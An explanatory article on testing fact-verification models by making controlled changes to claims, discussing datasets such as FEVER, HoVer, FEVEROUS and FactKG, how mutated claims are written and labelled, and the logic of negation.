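# Testing fact-verification models with controlled changes to claims

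## Checking a claim against evidence, and altering the claim to test the checker

In automated fact verification, a model called a *verifier* takes a *claim* and a text that serves as *evidence*, and outputs one of three *verdicts*: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to tell. The claim is a single sentence, such as "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals." The evidence might be "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals in sailing."

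Researchers can test whether a verifier bases its verdict on what the sentences mean by making one known change to the claim, called a *mutation*, while keeping the evidence the same. They then check whether the verdict changes when it should, and only then.

### Three verdicts, two stages

A claim is "supported" when the evidence *entails* it, meaning that the evidence cannot be true unless the claim is also true. For example, evidence that someone won two Olympic medals in sailing entails the claim that they won two Olympic medals. A claim is "refuted" when the evidence rules it out. Everything else is "not enough information", which covers more cases than people expect. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told annotators for *FEVER*, one of the most widely used datasets for the task, not to mark the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer,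 since a person can hold two citizenships. In practice the standard is a little looser than strict entailment, because the annotators asked themselves whether the selected sentences gave them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim.

A verdict describes how a claim relates to a piece of evidence, not whether the claim is true of the world. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because their evidence came from Wikipedia, which is only one source among many. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, add that many systems never assess the evidence itself, so "veracity" in this field means coherence with the trusted source. The claim about Marta Lind's medals, for example, has a correct verdict even though she does not exist and there is no fact about her medals.

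The correct verdict can also change while the claim stays the same. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won there in July 2019. A verifier that uses Halep's Wikipedia page as evidence should change its verdict to "refuted" once an editor adds the win.

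In a complete system, a retrieval stage searches a large collection for relevant passages, and the verifier then judges the claim against them. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built picked the five Wikipedia pages closest to the claim in wording, took five sentences from those pages, and passed them to an entailment model. It gave the right verdict for 50.9% of test claims, where guessing would give about 33%, but gave both the right verdict and the right evidence for only 31.9%. They checked 961 of the failures by hand and found that retrieval had turned up no correct evidence in 58% of them, while the entailment model had misjudged suitable evidence in 14%. A wrong answer from a whole system therefore does not reliably show that its verifier misunderstood anything. Many mutation tests avoid this problem by supplying the evidence and testing only the verifier.

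### Why a high score can mislead

Researchers usually grade a verifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of claims set aside before training that it judges correctly. But the same people, following the same instructions, wrote both the training claims and the held-out claims, so their habits of phrasing appear in both sets.

A *surface cue* is a word or pattern that predicts the verdict in a dataset without bearing on whether the evidence supports the claim. The phrase "did not" is a surface cue in FEVER. Refuted claims make up about a fifth of the training set, yet Schuster and colleagues found that 83% of the phrase's occurrences there were in refuted claims, as were 90% of those in the development set, which is held out from training. A verifier that answers "refuted" whenever a claim contains the phrase gains accuracy on both sets, and so does a claim-only baseline, a classifier that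 never receives the evidence.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a classifier must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It can do this by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by the object's position, which happened to match its category in both the training and test images. All three rules do well on held-out pictures of the same sort, so we can't tell from the score which one the classifier uses. Testing it on pictures with objects of random size would show whether it counts pixels. A standard neural network trained on the toy data had learned the position rule.

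A small edit to a claim can test whether a verifier relies on cues in the wording. If the edit changes the meaning but keeps most of the wording, a verifier that depends on those cues will give the same verdict as before. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that dataset authors make such edits by hand to their own test examples. The team did this for ten language datasets, and the performance of the best models at the time fell by up to 25%.

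In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on real claims containing numbers, with the evidence supplied. Its accuracy on true claims from the held-out test set was 95.8%, and it stayed at 95.8% when they wrote the same numbers another way, such as "three hundred fifty" for "350". When they replaced the correct number with a random one of the same length, accuracy fell to 12.5%. The model had learned to separate true claims from false ones in this dataset while making almost no use of the number in the claim.

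Not all larger models behave this way. In the same study, GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no special training for the task, rejected 90% of the claims with random numbers but accepted only 78% of the true originals.

### One claim, six mutations

The table shows the common kinds of mutation applied to the claim about Marta Lind. The evidence in each case is "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals in sailing."

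| Mutation | Claim | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Marta Lind won two Olympic medals. | Supported | The evidence entails it |
| Rewording | Marta Lind is a two-time Olympic medallist. | Supported | Same meaning |
| Negation | Marta Lind did not win two Olympic medals. | Refuted | Contradicts the evidence |
| More general | Marta Lind won an Olympic medal. | Supported | Anyone with two medals has one |
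| More specific | Marta Lind won two Olympic gold medals. | Not enough information | The colour of the medals is missing |
| Number swap | Marta Lind won three Olympic medals. | Refuted, if two is her full tally | Three exceeds the tally |
| Name swap | Ida Berg won two Olympic medals. | Not enough information | The evidence concerns someone else |

The kind of mutation does not determine the verdict by itself. "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals in sailing" is also more specific than the original claim, but the evidence supports it word for word. Judging changes to numbers requires a convention. Under the FEVER guidelines, a person who won five Academy Awards also won three, so changing "two" to "one" in Lind's claim leaves the verdict at "supported". Raising the number is harder to judge, because the verdict is "refuted" only if the evidence is read as giving her whole tally. An annotator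 who allows for a third medal in some other sport would have to answer "not enough information".

The effect of a change also depends on the claim's original verdict. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) use a claim that the film *Bullitt* was directed by someone who, according to the evidence, only produced it. Adding "not" to the claim changes the verdict from "refuted" to "supported".

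### Two expectations, and two ways to fail

In each row of the table, the verdict should either stay the same or change to a particular other verdict. Both expectations have a precedent in CheckList, a method for testing language models using only their inputs and outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method from software engineering. An *invariance test* changes an input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, if a sentiment model rates a tweet to an airline as positive, replacing one city in the tweet with another should not change the rating. A *directional expectation test* makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet must not make the rating more positive.

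Both derive from metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs of two related runs of a program compare as expected, even when the programmer doesn't know what either output should be. CheckList can therefore work on unlabelled examples.

The two tests are easy to state for claims. Let f(c, e) be the verifier's verdict on claim c given evidence e, and let c′ be the mutated claim.

- For a *verdict-preserving mutation*, the test is whether f(c′, e) = f(c, e).
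- For a *verdict-changing mutation*, the test is whether f(c′, e) = v, where v is the verdict that the new meaning requires.

In a directional test, the verdict must change to the correct one. If adding "not" to Lind's claim moves a verifier from "supported" to "not enough information", its verdict has changed but is still wrong. Builders of claim benchmarks usually also know the correct verdict for the original claim, so they can compare both answers with it. Without that comparison, a verifier that gives the same wrong verdict before and after a rewording passes the invariance test.

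When a claim is altered, a verifier may wrongly change its verdict though the meaning stayed the same, or wrongly keep its verdict though the meaning changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call these errors *oversensitivity* and *overstability*. Image classifiers were known to be oversensitive, since imperceptible noise could alter their answers. Jia and Liang argued that language models of the time were instead overstable. They added a sentence to the end of a paragraph, using many of the question's words but writing about something else. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4% across sixteen question-answering models, because the models could not distinguish a sentence that answered the question from one that merely resembled it.

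The same model can react to changes that should not matter and miss changes that should. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the language model BERT after training it to spot duplicate questions, a task on which it scored 91.1% by the usual measure. BERT failed in 11.8% of cases when they changed a name in both questions, which should not affect the answer. It failed in 35.1% of cases when they changed the name in only one question, which means the two are no longer duplicates.

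Not all verifiers lean towards overstability. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) replaced exact figures in true claims with ranges that contained them, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for "25 percent". Gemini 2.5 Flash, run without its extended reasoning mode, accepted 83% of the original true claims but only 44% of those with ranges. It rejected 93% of claims whose range excluded the correct figure, so it would have scored well on a benchmark made up only of falsified numbers.

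A test needs both invariance and directional mutations, because a program that always answered "supported" would pass every invariance test, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would pass many directional tests. Passing both kinds is still limited evidence that a verifier works. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. These sets can reveal that a model's decision boundary is wrong near a given example, but they cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can write out every nearby sentence.

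### What does not count as mutating a claim

Several other tests also make life difficult for a verifier, and researchers often report them alongside claim mutations. They measure different things.

Typing errors are the easiest change to separate from the others. "Marta Lind won two Olmypic medals" has the same verdict as the original, so it is formally an invariance test, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it as one. But they class it under robustness, separately from negation and word meaning, and it tests tolerance of bad spelling. Thorne and Vlachos also treat swapped letters as a separate kind of attack, one that deliberately introduces errors but is unlikely to change the meaning by accident. Under the FEVER guidelines, a claim with a typo is not a proper claim, and annotators were to skip it.

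Altering the evidence is closer to claim mutation, and people confuse the two more readily. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, sort attacks by whether they target the claim, the evidence or the claim-evidence pair. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, hold the claim fixed and use Wikipedia revisions to change the evidence. One sentence put sales of the Toyota Prius family at 4.7 million, and a later version put them at 5.264 million. The first version refutes a claim that sales exceeded five million, and the later one supports it.

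The 2026 experiments by Aarnes and Setty suggest that a verifier good at one of these is not necessarily good at the other. After training on claims with altered numbers, Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% on numerical revisions of this kind, compared with 91.0% without that training. The training had led it to check whether two figures were roughly equal, so it classified "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million. Training on both sorts of example together removed the problem.

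Other claims are hard to check mainly because the evidence is hard to find or combine. To check that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a system needs one Wikipedia page for the location of the riots and another for the population of Los Angeles County. *DeSePtion* (2020) describes claims written to require several such steps. The fact-checking systems tested on them failed, on average, on 88% of the supported claims and 93% of the refuted ones. The scoring counts a correct verdict with the wrong evidence as a failure, so these figures combine errors in finding evidence with errors in judging the claim.

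An ordinary mutation can fall into this category when the test covers a whole system. Liu and colleagues list an attack that replaces a name with a generic term, such as "university" for "Harvard University". This makes the claim more general, but it mainly leaves the retrieval stage with little to search for.

Whether "not enough information" is the correct verdict also depends on the evidence the claim is checked against. If the only evidence is the sentence about sailing, it is the correct verdict for "Marta Lind won two Olympic gold medals." FEVER uses this verdict only for claims that nothing in Wikipedia can settle, so a single Wikipedia page of Olympic results would be enough to make it wrong.

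## How mutated claims are written and labelled

Building a mutation test requires writing the altered claims and deciding the correct verdict for each one. Thorne and colleagues had people do both when they built FEVER in 2018, and many later datasets reuse or modify their procedure. Other builders have used software for one or both tasks, which is much cheaper and produces different kinds of errors.

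### From a Wikipedia sentence to six mutations

The FEVER team started with the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, as they stood in June 2017. An annotator received one random sentence from these sections and used it to write several claims, each stating a single fact about the page's subject.

The team gave annotators a "dictionary" with each source sentence, listing the terms linked in it and the opening sentence of each linked page. This was a compromise, because claims based on the sentence alone would have been little more than paraphrases and trivial to verify, while those drawn from annotators' own knowledge might have been impossible to check against Wikipedia. For example, one source sentence describes Canada's land as mostly forest, tundra and mountains, and the dictionary entry for tundra mentions that cold and short growing seasons hinder trees. The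 claim "In some areas of Canada, it is difficult for trees to grow" combines the two.

The same annotator then mutated each claim, with a prompt for each of six mutation types. Thorne and colleagues adapted the types from natural logic, a method of working out entailments from changes to individual words and phrases. Their guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK." The guidelines give no verdicts for these examples, but some follow from the meaning if the evidence supports the original:

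| Mutation | Example | Verdict if the original is supported |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | Supported |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | Refuted |
| Substitute similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Depends on the evidence |
| Substitute dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | Depends on the evidence |
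| More specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Depends on the evidence |
| More general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | Supported, given that the UK was in the EU |

A similar substitution replaces something with another thing of the same kind, here one country with another. A dissimilar substitution replaces it with something of a different kind, such as a dinner. Either can produce a true claim, since Obama did visit France and did attend the dinner. The instructions allowed mutations to be true or false, and annotators could use their own knowledge of the world for this step. They had about a minute for each mutation and could leave a box blank if they couldn't think of anything suitable.

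Negation was the hardest type of mutation to write. In trials, most annotators struggled to do more than add "not" to the original claim. Thorne and colleagues responded with many more examples and redesigned the screen to show all six types at once. The new screen also highlighted any mutation containing "not", to discourage annotators from relying on it. A diagram of categories helped annotators judge how similar two things were. These measures had limited success, since "did not" still strongly predicts the "refuted" verdict in the finished dataset.

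Some mutation types also produced far more unusable claims than others. Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, reports that later annotators rejected as ambiguous 1.6% of unmutated claims, 3.7% of rephrased ones, 5.9% of negated ones, 6.5% of more general ones and 12.4% of dissimilar substitutions. Writers asked to generalise a claim produced "Chris Evans worked." and "Sons of Anarchy premiered.", which are grammatical but contain almost no information. Dissimilar substitutions were often nonsense, as when someone replaced "truck" with "cat" in a claim about articulated trucks. FEVER leaves out all the rejected claims.

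### Labelling without the source sentence

Annotators decided the verdicts in a separate task. They knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence. They read the introduction of that page, added sentences from linked pages or any other page they chose, and marked the sentences that settled the claim. If they found none, the verdict was "not enough information". They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

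Annotators could not see the source sentence, so they had to look for evidence, as a fact-checker would, instead of comparing the claim with the sentence behind it. For almost a third of the claims, they found more than one suitable sentence. Hiding the source sentence also meant that the mutation type did not determine the verdict, since annotators labelled a negated claim "refuted" only if they found a sentence that refuted it.

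The finished dataset has 185,445 claims: 93,367 supported, 43,107 refuted and 48,971 labelled "not enough information". The training set is unbalanced, with 80,035 supported claims and 29,775 refuted ones, while the development and test sets contain equal numbers of each verdict. According to Thorne's figures, about four-fifths of the claims are mutations, yet half of all claims are supported. Even if every unmutated claim is supported, roughly two in five mutated claims must be too.

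To see how consistent the verdicts were, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label the same 7,506 claims. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means perfect agreement. FEVER's value was 0.6841. If the sample had the same mix of verdicts as the whole dataset, two annotators would have agreed on about 80% of claims. SNLI, an earlier entailment dataset, had a reported value of 0.7 for an easier task in which annotators did not have to find the evidence.

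The team also checked 227 finished examples themselves and found 91.2% correct. Only four had the wrong verdict. Most of the other errors were claims that should not have passed, or evidence that was insufficient for the verdict.

The least reliable verdict is "not enough information", because it depends on a search that found nothing. Thorne describes a check in which expert annotators, with no time limit, looked for every piece of evidence on 2,079 claims. Ordinary annotators had found 72% of the evidence that the experts found. But for about 200 claims the ordinary annotators had evidence that the experts lacked, and for most of these they had found support where the experts answered "not enough information". Wikipedia may therefore contain evidence that settles some of the FEVER claims with this verdict, and a verifier that finds it will be marked wrong.

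### What HoVer and FEVEROUS changed

Most FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HOVER* to include claims that need up to four. Crowd workers turned question-and-answer pairs from an existing dataset into claims, then replaced names with descriptions that a reader must look up elsewhere. For example, the racing driver Patrick Carpentier became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". The dataset has 26,171 claims, some several sentences long.

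Human annotators wrote the more general, more specific and negated versions, under tighter rules than FEVER's. They could not change the titles of the supporting articles, so that verifying the new claim would require the same evidence as verifying the old one. They could not change the places named in a claim either. If "Manhattan" became "New York", verifying the claim would also require knowing that Manhattan is in New York, which the evidence might not mention. FEVER's own example of generalising, from the UK to "a country in the EU", would have broken this rule.

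Jiang and colleagues used BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to make word substitutions because people kept choosing from a small, fixed vocabulary. They hid a word that was neither a name nor a function word, had BERT predict a replacement, and kept it only if it was moderately close in meaning to the original by BERT's own measure. Three annotators then judged whether the sentence was logical and grammatical, and 500 claims remained after this check and the later labelling. One example changes "songs" to "tracks", which hardly affects the meaning, and "songwriter" to "producer", which clearly does, so nobody could infer the verdict just from knowing that BERT had replaced a word.

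A second program swapped names. It picked a name from the claim, other than the title of a supporting article, and replaced it with one of the same type from eight distractor documents, which are articles that resemble the question in wording but do not answer it. The new name therefore tends to suit the topic. However, one published example lists a director's films as *Showtime*, *Failure to Launch* and "Steve Jaggi", presumably because the software misclassified the film title *Marmaduke* as a person's name. The label, "not supported", is correct, but a verifier could reach it just by noticing a person's name in a list of films.

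Unlike FEVER's labellers, HoVer's received the supporting facts instead of searching for them, and saw the mutated words highlighted to reduce their workload. Five people labelled each claim, and Jiang and colleagues discarded the 2,222 claims on which fewer than three agreed. Agreement between labellers, measured by kappa, was 0.63.

Even so, the annotators could not reliably separate "refuted" from "not enough information". When another annotator labelled 100 of the finished claims, only 63% of the verdicts matched the majority's. One difficult claim was that the actor Emilia Fox was educated at Blandford Forum. According to the evidence, she attended Bryanston School, but this does not clearly contradict the claim because she could have attended both. Most of the disagreement was between these two verdicts, so the match rose to 90% when Jiang and colleagues merged them into "not supported".

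The merger makes HoVer's labels more reliable but its tests less informative, because a verifier that treats every unmentioned detail as false loses no points for this serious mistake. Merging also did not remove all the doubtful cases. *Veri-R1* (2025), a paper on training verifiers by reinforcement learning, still describes many of the dataset's claims as ambiguous, though it gives no count.

Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, kept all three verdicts but drew the boundary elsewhere. Their dataset has 87,026 claims, which annotators wrote from four consecutive Wikipedia sentences or from a table. For each such extract the annotator wrote three claims, of which the third was a mutation of one of the others. The interface picked the mutation type at random, with these probabilities:

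| Mutation | Share | Example, from "John E. Moss was a politician of the US Democratic party." |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 30% | John E. Moss has never ran for office. |
| Entity substitution | 30% | John E. Moss was a politician of the US Republican Party. |
| More specific | 15% | The same claim, with "for California's 3rd congressional district" added |
| Generalisation | 15% | John E. Moss was a US American politician. |
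| Paraphrase | 10% | John E. Moss was a US American politician of the Democratic party. |

The list combines FEVER's two kinds of substitution into one and assigns 60% of the mutations to negation and substitution, the types most likely to produce a refuted claim. The guidelines warn writers not to confuse negating a claim with making it false.

A different annotator then searched Wikipedia and chose the verdict. Aly and colleagues considered FEVER's verdict of "not enough information" for "Shakira is Canadian" forced. They told annotators to mark a claim as refuted if, given the evidence, it would mislead them. The same claim with the same evidence is therefore "not enough information" in FEVER and "refuted" in FEVEROUS, and a verifier trained on one dataset will appear to make errors on the other. In FEVEROUS, 4,242 claims (about 5%) have the verdict "not enough information", compared with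 26% in FEVER.

Agreement on verdicts in FEVEROUS had a kappa of 0.65, which rose to 0.92 where two annotators had picked identical evidence. Aly and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from the search for evidence. HoVer's labellers disagreed even though they all had the same facts, which suggests that this conclusion does not hold everywhere. The instructions may explain the difference. HoVer's labellers had to ask whether a claim could *possibly* be true, which invites far-fetched exceptions, whereas the FEVEROUS question lets annotators ignore them.

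### Deriving the verdict by rule

In FEVER, HoVer and FEVEROUS, people decide the verdict for a mutated claim by comparing it with evidence. The alternative is to infer the verdict from the original claim's verdict and the type of mutation. This is easiest when the evidence is a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them.

In *FACTKG*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built 108,674 claims this way from DBpedia, a knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia. The graph lists Meyer Werft as the shipbuilder of the *AIDAstella*, so "AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft" is supported. The researchers took the supported claims from an existing collection of sentences paired with graph facts, and made the refuted ones mainly by substitution.

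To replace an entity, their program looked for another of the same type more than four links away in the graph from everything named in the claim. A separate entailment model then compared the old and new sentences, and the program kept the substitution only if the model found a contradiction in both directions. The program instead replaced the relation in some claims, for example changing a player's current team to a former team. The rules for negated claims are more complicated because the verdict depends on which part of the claim the "not" applies to.

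Random substitution can leave a claim true. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a claim that says the White House is in Washington, D.C. is still true after "America" replaces the city. To check how often this happened, two graduate students reviewed 1,000 substituted claims, and both judged 99.4% of them to be refuted.

That is a better record than most human labelling, but it covers only substitution. FactKG also contains claims in conversational style, and one of its rules reverses the verdict when a template puts "I wish that", "If only" or "I imagined that" before a statement. The reversal is reasonable for "I wish that Obama was president", which suggests that he was not. It is much harder to justify for "I imagined that Obama was president", since people can imagine things that are also true.

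Rules can be applied to ordinary text too. Aarnes and Setty labelled their altered numerical claims by type. A true claim stays true if its number keeps the same value in another form, and becomes false if the value changes. One of their six types replaces the digits with "#" symbols, and they label the result false. But without its number, a claim that unemployment fell to "###" percent is uncheckable rather than false. With three verdicts available, "not enough information" would be the natural choice.

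The labelling convention for masked claims has a large effect on the results. GPT-5.4 Pro gave the expected answer on only 17% of masked claims that had originally been true, and its average over all six types was 74%. Based on the published figures, that average would be about 87% without the masked claims. A small Qwen3 model trained on such claims scored 100% on them. It had learned the convention, which doesn't necessarily mean it had learned to read numbers more carefully.

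### What each method costs, and where it goes wrong

Writing and labelling claims by hand takes a lot of time. In FEVEROUS, writing three claims took an average of 373 seconds and verifying one took 165, or roughly 7,000 hours for the whole dataset. That excludes repeated labelling and annotator training, which most people who applied to write claims did not pass. Once someone has written a mutation rule, applying it to each claim takes almost no work, so a dataset builder can make every possible mutation of every claim.

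Human labellers make scattered errors that are hard to predict. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a paper on correcting false claims, found that annotators had accepted "A U.S. state is Phoenix, Arizona" as true, although Phoenix is a city. To estimate how common such mistakes are, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, including HoVer. They ran four language models on the examples and selected those where a model's answer differed from the human label and three automated judges accepted the model's reasoning. People then inspected the 344 selected examples and found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). Nineteen of the ambiguous examples were among the 300 from HoVer. The true figures could be higher, since nobody inspected the examples where the models' answers matched the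 labels.

Errors on this scale can change how verifiers rank. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, fell from second to fifth among nine models, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second.

An error in a labelling rule affects every claim the rule applies to. If the rule for masked numbers is wrong, the score for that mutation type is unreliable however many claims are tested. Rules also carry over mistakes in the original labels. One true claim wrongly marked as false can produce half a dozen mislabelled mutations, whereas a person who labels each mutation afresh might notice the mistake.

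A rule cannot derive the verdict for a more specific claim, or one with a new name, from the mutation type alone, because the verdict depends on what else the evidence contains. FactKG and the numerical claims of Aarnes and Setty avoid part of this difficulty by having only two verdicts. Negating a claim does not always reverse its verdict either. FEVER's example of a negated claim, "Obama has never been to the UK before", contradicts the claim that he toured the UK, but both would be false if his only visit had been a short one to London. In that case, a rule that changes "refuted" to "supported" for every negated claim would mislabel the example.

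Some builders let software write and provisionally label the claims, then have people check them. For *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific answers with errors inserted, software negated a statement or replaced an entity in each answer, and human reviewers kept the result only if it was both plausible and false. In the final batch of 400, 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements passed. FactKG's 99.4% was higher partly because its reviewers were asked only whether a claim was refuted, and an absurd claim passes that test easily. Choosing a replacement from a distant part of the graph makes the label more likely to be correct, but probably also makes the falsehood easier to spot.

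Automatic filters have a similar drawback. *ClimateViz* (2025), a set of claims about climate charts, includes refuted claims made by reversing trends, exaggerating quantities and swapping terms such as "maximum" and "minimum". The filter kept a claim only if a model scored it above 0.8 as a contradiction, and two experts then checked every remaining claim against its chart. The experts could remove bad labels that passed the filter, but they never saw the genuine contradictions that the model had failed to recognise, which might have been the hardest tests for other models.

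## Negating a claim

Negation is an easy mutation to label when exactly one of the original claim and its negation must be true, because the two then have opposite verdicts. But people and programs asked to negate a claim often write something stronger, which can be false even when the original is also false.

### Contradictories and contraries

Two claims are *contradictories* if, in every possible situation, exactly one of them is true. "Marta Lind won an Olympic medal" and "Marta Lind did not win an Olympic medal" are contradictories. Two claims are *contraries* if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "Marta Lind's first medal was gold" and "Marta Lind's first medal was silver" are contraries, because the medal might have been bronze.

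A claim is supported if it is true in every situation that fits the evidence and refuted if it is false in all of them. If it is true in some and false in others, the verdict is "not enough information". The contradictory of a claim is true in exactly the situations where the claim is false, so replacing a claim with its contradictory changes the correct verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or vice versa, and leaves "not enough information" unchanged.

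We can infer less about the verdict on a contrary from the verdict on the original claim. If the evidence supports the original, it refutes the contrary. But if the evidence refutes the original, the contrary could have any verdict. For example, knowing that Lind's first medal wasn't gold leaves both silver and bronze open. If the evidence doesn't settle the original, it can't support the contrary, because evidence that supports the contrary also refutes the original.

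| Verdict for the original | Verdict for its contradictory | Verdict for a contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Refuted | Refuted |
| Refuted | Supported | Any of the three |
| Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information or refuted |

FEVER's example of negation turns "Barack Obama toured the UK" into "Obama has never been to the UK before". Thorne and colleagues justify it on the grounds that Obama could not have toured a country without having been there. This shows only that the two claims cannot both be true. Both would be false if he had made a single short visit, so the new claim is a contrary of the original. The contradictory is "Barack Obama did not tour the UK."

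The bottom row of the table also applies to this example. Suppose the only evidence is that Obama once flew to London. We can't tell whether he toured the country, so the verdict on both the original claim and its contradictory is "not enough information". But the evidence refutes the claim that he has never been there.

A sentence can be the contradictory of one claim and a contrary of another. The FEVER guidelines give "Schindler's List received no awards" as an example of a claim refuted by evidence that the film won seven Academy Awards. This sentence is the contradictory of "Schindler's List received an award", but only a contrary of "Schindler's List received seven Academy Awards", since both claims would be false if the film had won three Academy Awards. Negating a specific claim with a word such as "no" or "never" tends to produce a contrary, because the new claim denies much more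 than the original asserted.

### The forms a negation can take

Annotators can negate a claim in many ways without using "not", but some of these change the meaning in ways the annotator may not intend. The table gives verdicts for several negations of "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals", first with evidence that she won two, then with evidence that she won exactly one.

| Claim | Evidence: two medals | Evidence: exactly one medal |
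|---|---|---|
| Marta Lind won two Olympic medals. | Supported | Refuted |
| Marta Lind did not win two Olympic medals. | Refuted | Supported |
| Marta Lind never won an Olympic medal. | Refuted | Refuted |
| Marta Lind failed to win two Olympic medals. | Refuted | Supported, if she tried |
| Marta Lind lost two Olympic medals. | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Marta Lind hardly won any Olympic medals. | Too vague to judge | Too vague to judge |
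| It is not true that Marta Lind did not win two Olympic medals. | Supported | Refuted |

"Did not" and "never" have the same verdict in the middle column but different verdicts in the last column. A test builder therefore has to distinguish contradictories from contraries when negating refuted claims, but not when negating supported ones.

Even adding a plain "not" requires care when the claim contains a number. Under FEVER's convention for numbers, "won two medals" means at least two and "did not win two medals" means fewer than two. But in conversation people also say "She didn't win two medals, she won three." If a labeller reads the original as "at least two" and the negation as "not exactly two", evidence of three medals will support both claims, so they are no longer contradictories.

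Replacing a word with its antonym is less reliable. Changing "won two medals" to "lost two medals" fails because losing medals most naturally means mislaying them, which Lind could do only after winning them. Some antonyms give contradictories, such as "even" and "odd", because every whole number is one or the other. Others, such as "tall" and "short", give contraries, because both are false of a person of medium height.

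Some opposites don't exclude each other. The FEVER guidelines allow annotators to refute a claim with a sentence that contains its antonym. In their example, the claim "Water occurs artificially" is refuted by a sentence saying that water also occurs in nature as snow and glaciers. But water can both occur in nature and be produced in a laboratory, so that sentence, read strictly, doesn't settle the claim.

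"Failed to" suggests that Lind tried. This makes no difference if she won two medals, because the claim is false anyway. Evidence that she never competed at the Olympics supports "did not win two Olympic medals", but annotators might disagree about whether it supports "failed to win". FEVER's annotation screen highlighted "not", but it would not have highlighted "failed to".

"Hardly" makes the claim a matter of degree, because whether two medals count as "hardly any" depends on whether the swimmer is compared with the most successful Olympic swimmers or with almost anyone else. Thorne and colleagues let annotators flag claims containing "rarely", "barely" or similar words as ambiguous, which keeps those claims out of the dataset. "Barely" can also mislead a program that treats it as a negation, because "Marta Lind barely won two Olympic medals" means that she did win them.

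Two negations cancel out if each produces a contradictory, but not if one produces a contrary. For example, "Obama has never been to the UK" is a contrary of "Obama toured the UK", and negating it means only that he has been there. If his only visit was for one meeting, the evidence refutes the original claim but supports the double negation. "Not unsuccessful" is weaker than "successful" for the same reason.

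Language models still have trouble with stacked negations even when the logic is simple. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on 50% of the items with nested negation, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y", compared with 84% of those about conditional fallacies and 86% of those about propositional logic. Asking it to reason in steps had little effect overall. The researchers checked the 350 sets of templates behind the items by hand, so errors in the logic or grammar are unlikely to explain the gap. But the templates use formal phrasing that is rare in ordinary claims.

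### What the "not" applies to

The *scope* of a negation is the part of the sentence that it denies. Scope matters most when a claim combines several facts, as in "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals and competed in sailing." A writer can deny the whole claim ("It is not true that Lind both won two medals and competed in sailing"), just one part ("Lind won two medals but did not compete in sailing"), or each part separately ("Lind neither won two medals nor competed in sailing").

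| True parts | A and B | Not (A and B) | Not A, but B | A, but not B | Neither A nor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | True | False | False | False | False |
| A only | False | True | False | True | False |
| B only | False | True | True | False | False |
| None | False | True | False | False | True |

If both parts of the original claim are true, every negation in the table is false, so a negated version of a supported claim is always refuted. If the original is false, denying the whole claim always gives a true claim, but denying individual parts does so only if the writer denies exactly the false parts.

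For FactKG, Kim and colleagues gave 16 examples to GPT-J, a language model from 2021, and had it add negations to claims that combine several facts. They label any negation of a supported claim "refuted". They had made the refuted claims by swapping in wrong entities, and negating one makes it supported only if the negation covers every part that contains a swapped entity. Their worked examples show that the correct parts must also stay unnegated.

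The examples concern the *AIDAstella*, which Meyer Werft, a company in Papenburg, built. Each claim below begins "AIDAstella was":

| Rest of the claim | FactKG label |
|---|---|
| built by Meyer Werft in New York | Refuted |
| built by Meyer Werft, not in New York | Supported |
| not built by Meyer Werft in New York | Refuted |
| not built by Meyer Werft, not in New York | Refuted |
| built by Samsung in Papenburg | Refuted |
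| not built by Samsung in Papenburg | Refuted |
| built by Samsung, not in Papenburg | Refuted |
| not built by Samsung, not in Papenburg | Supported |

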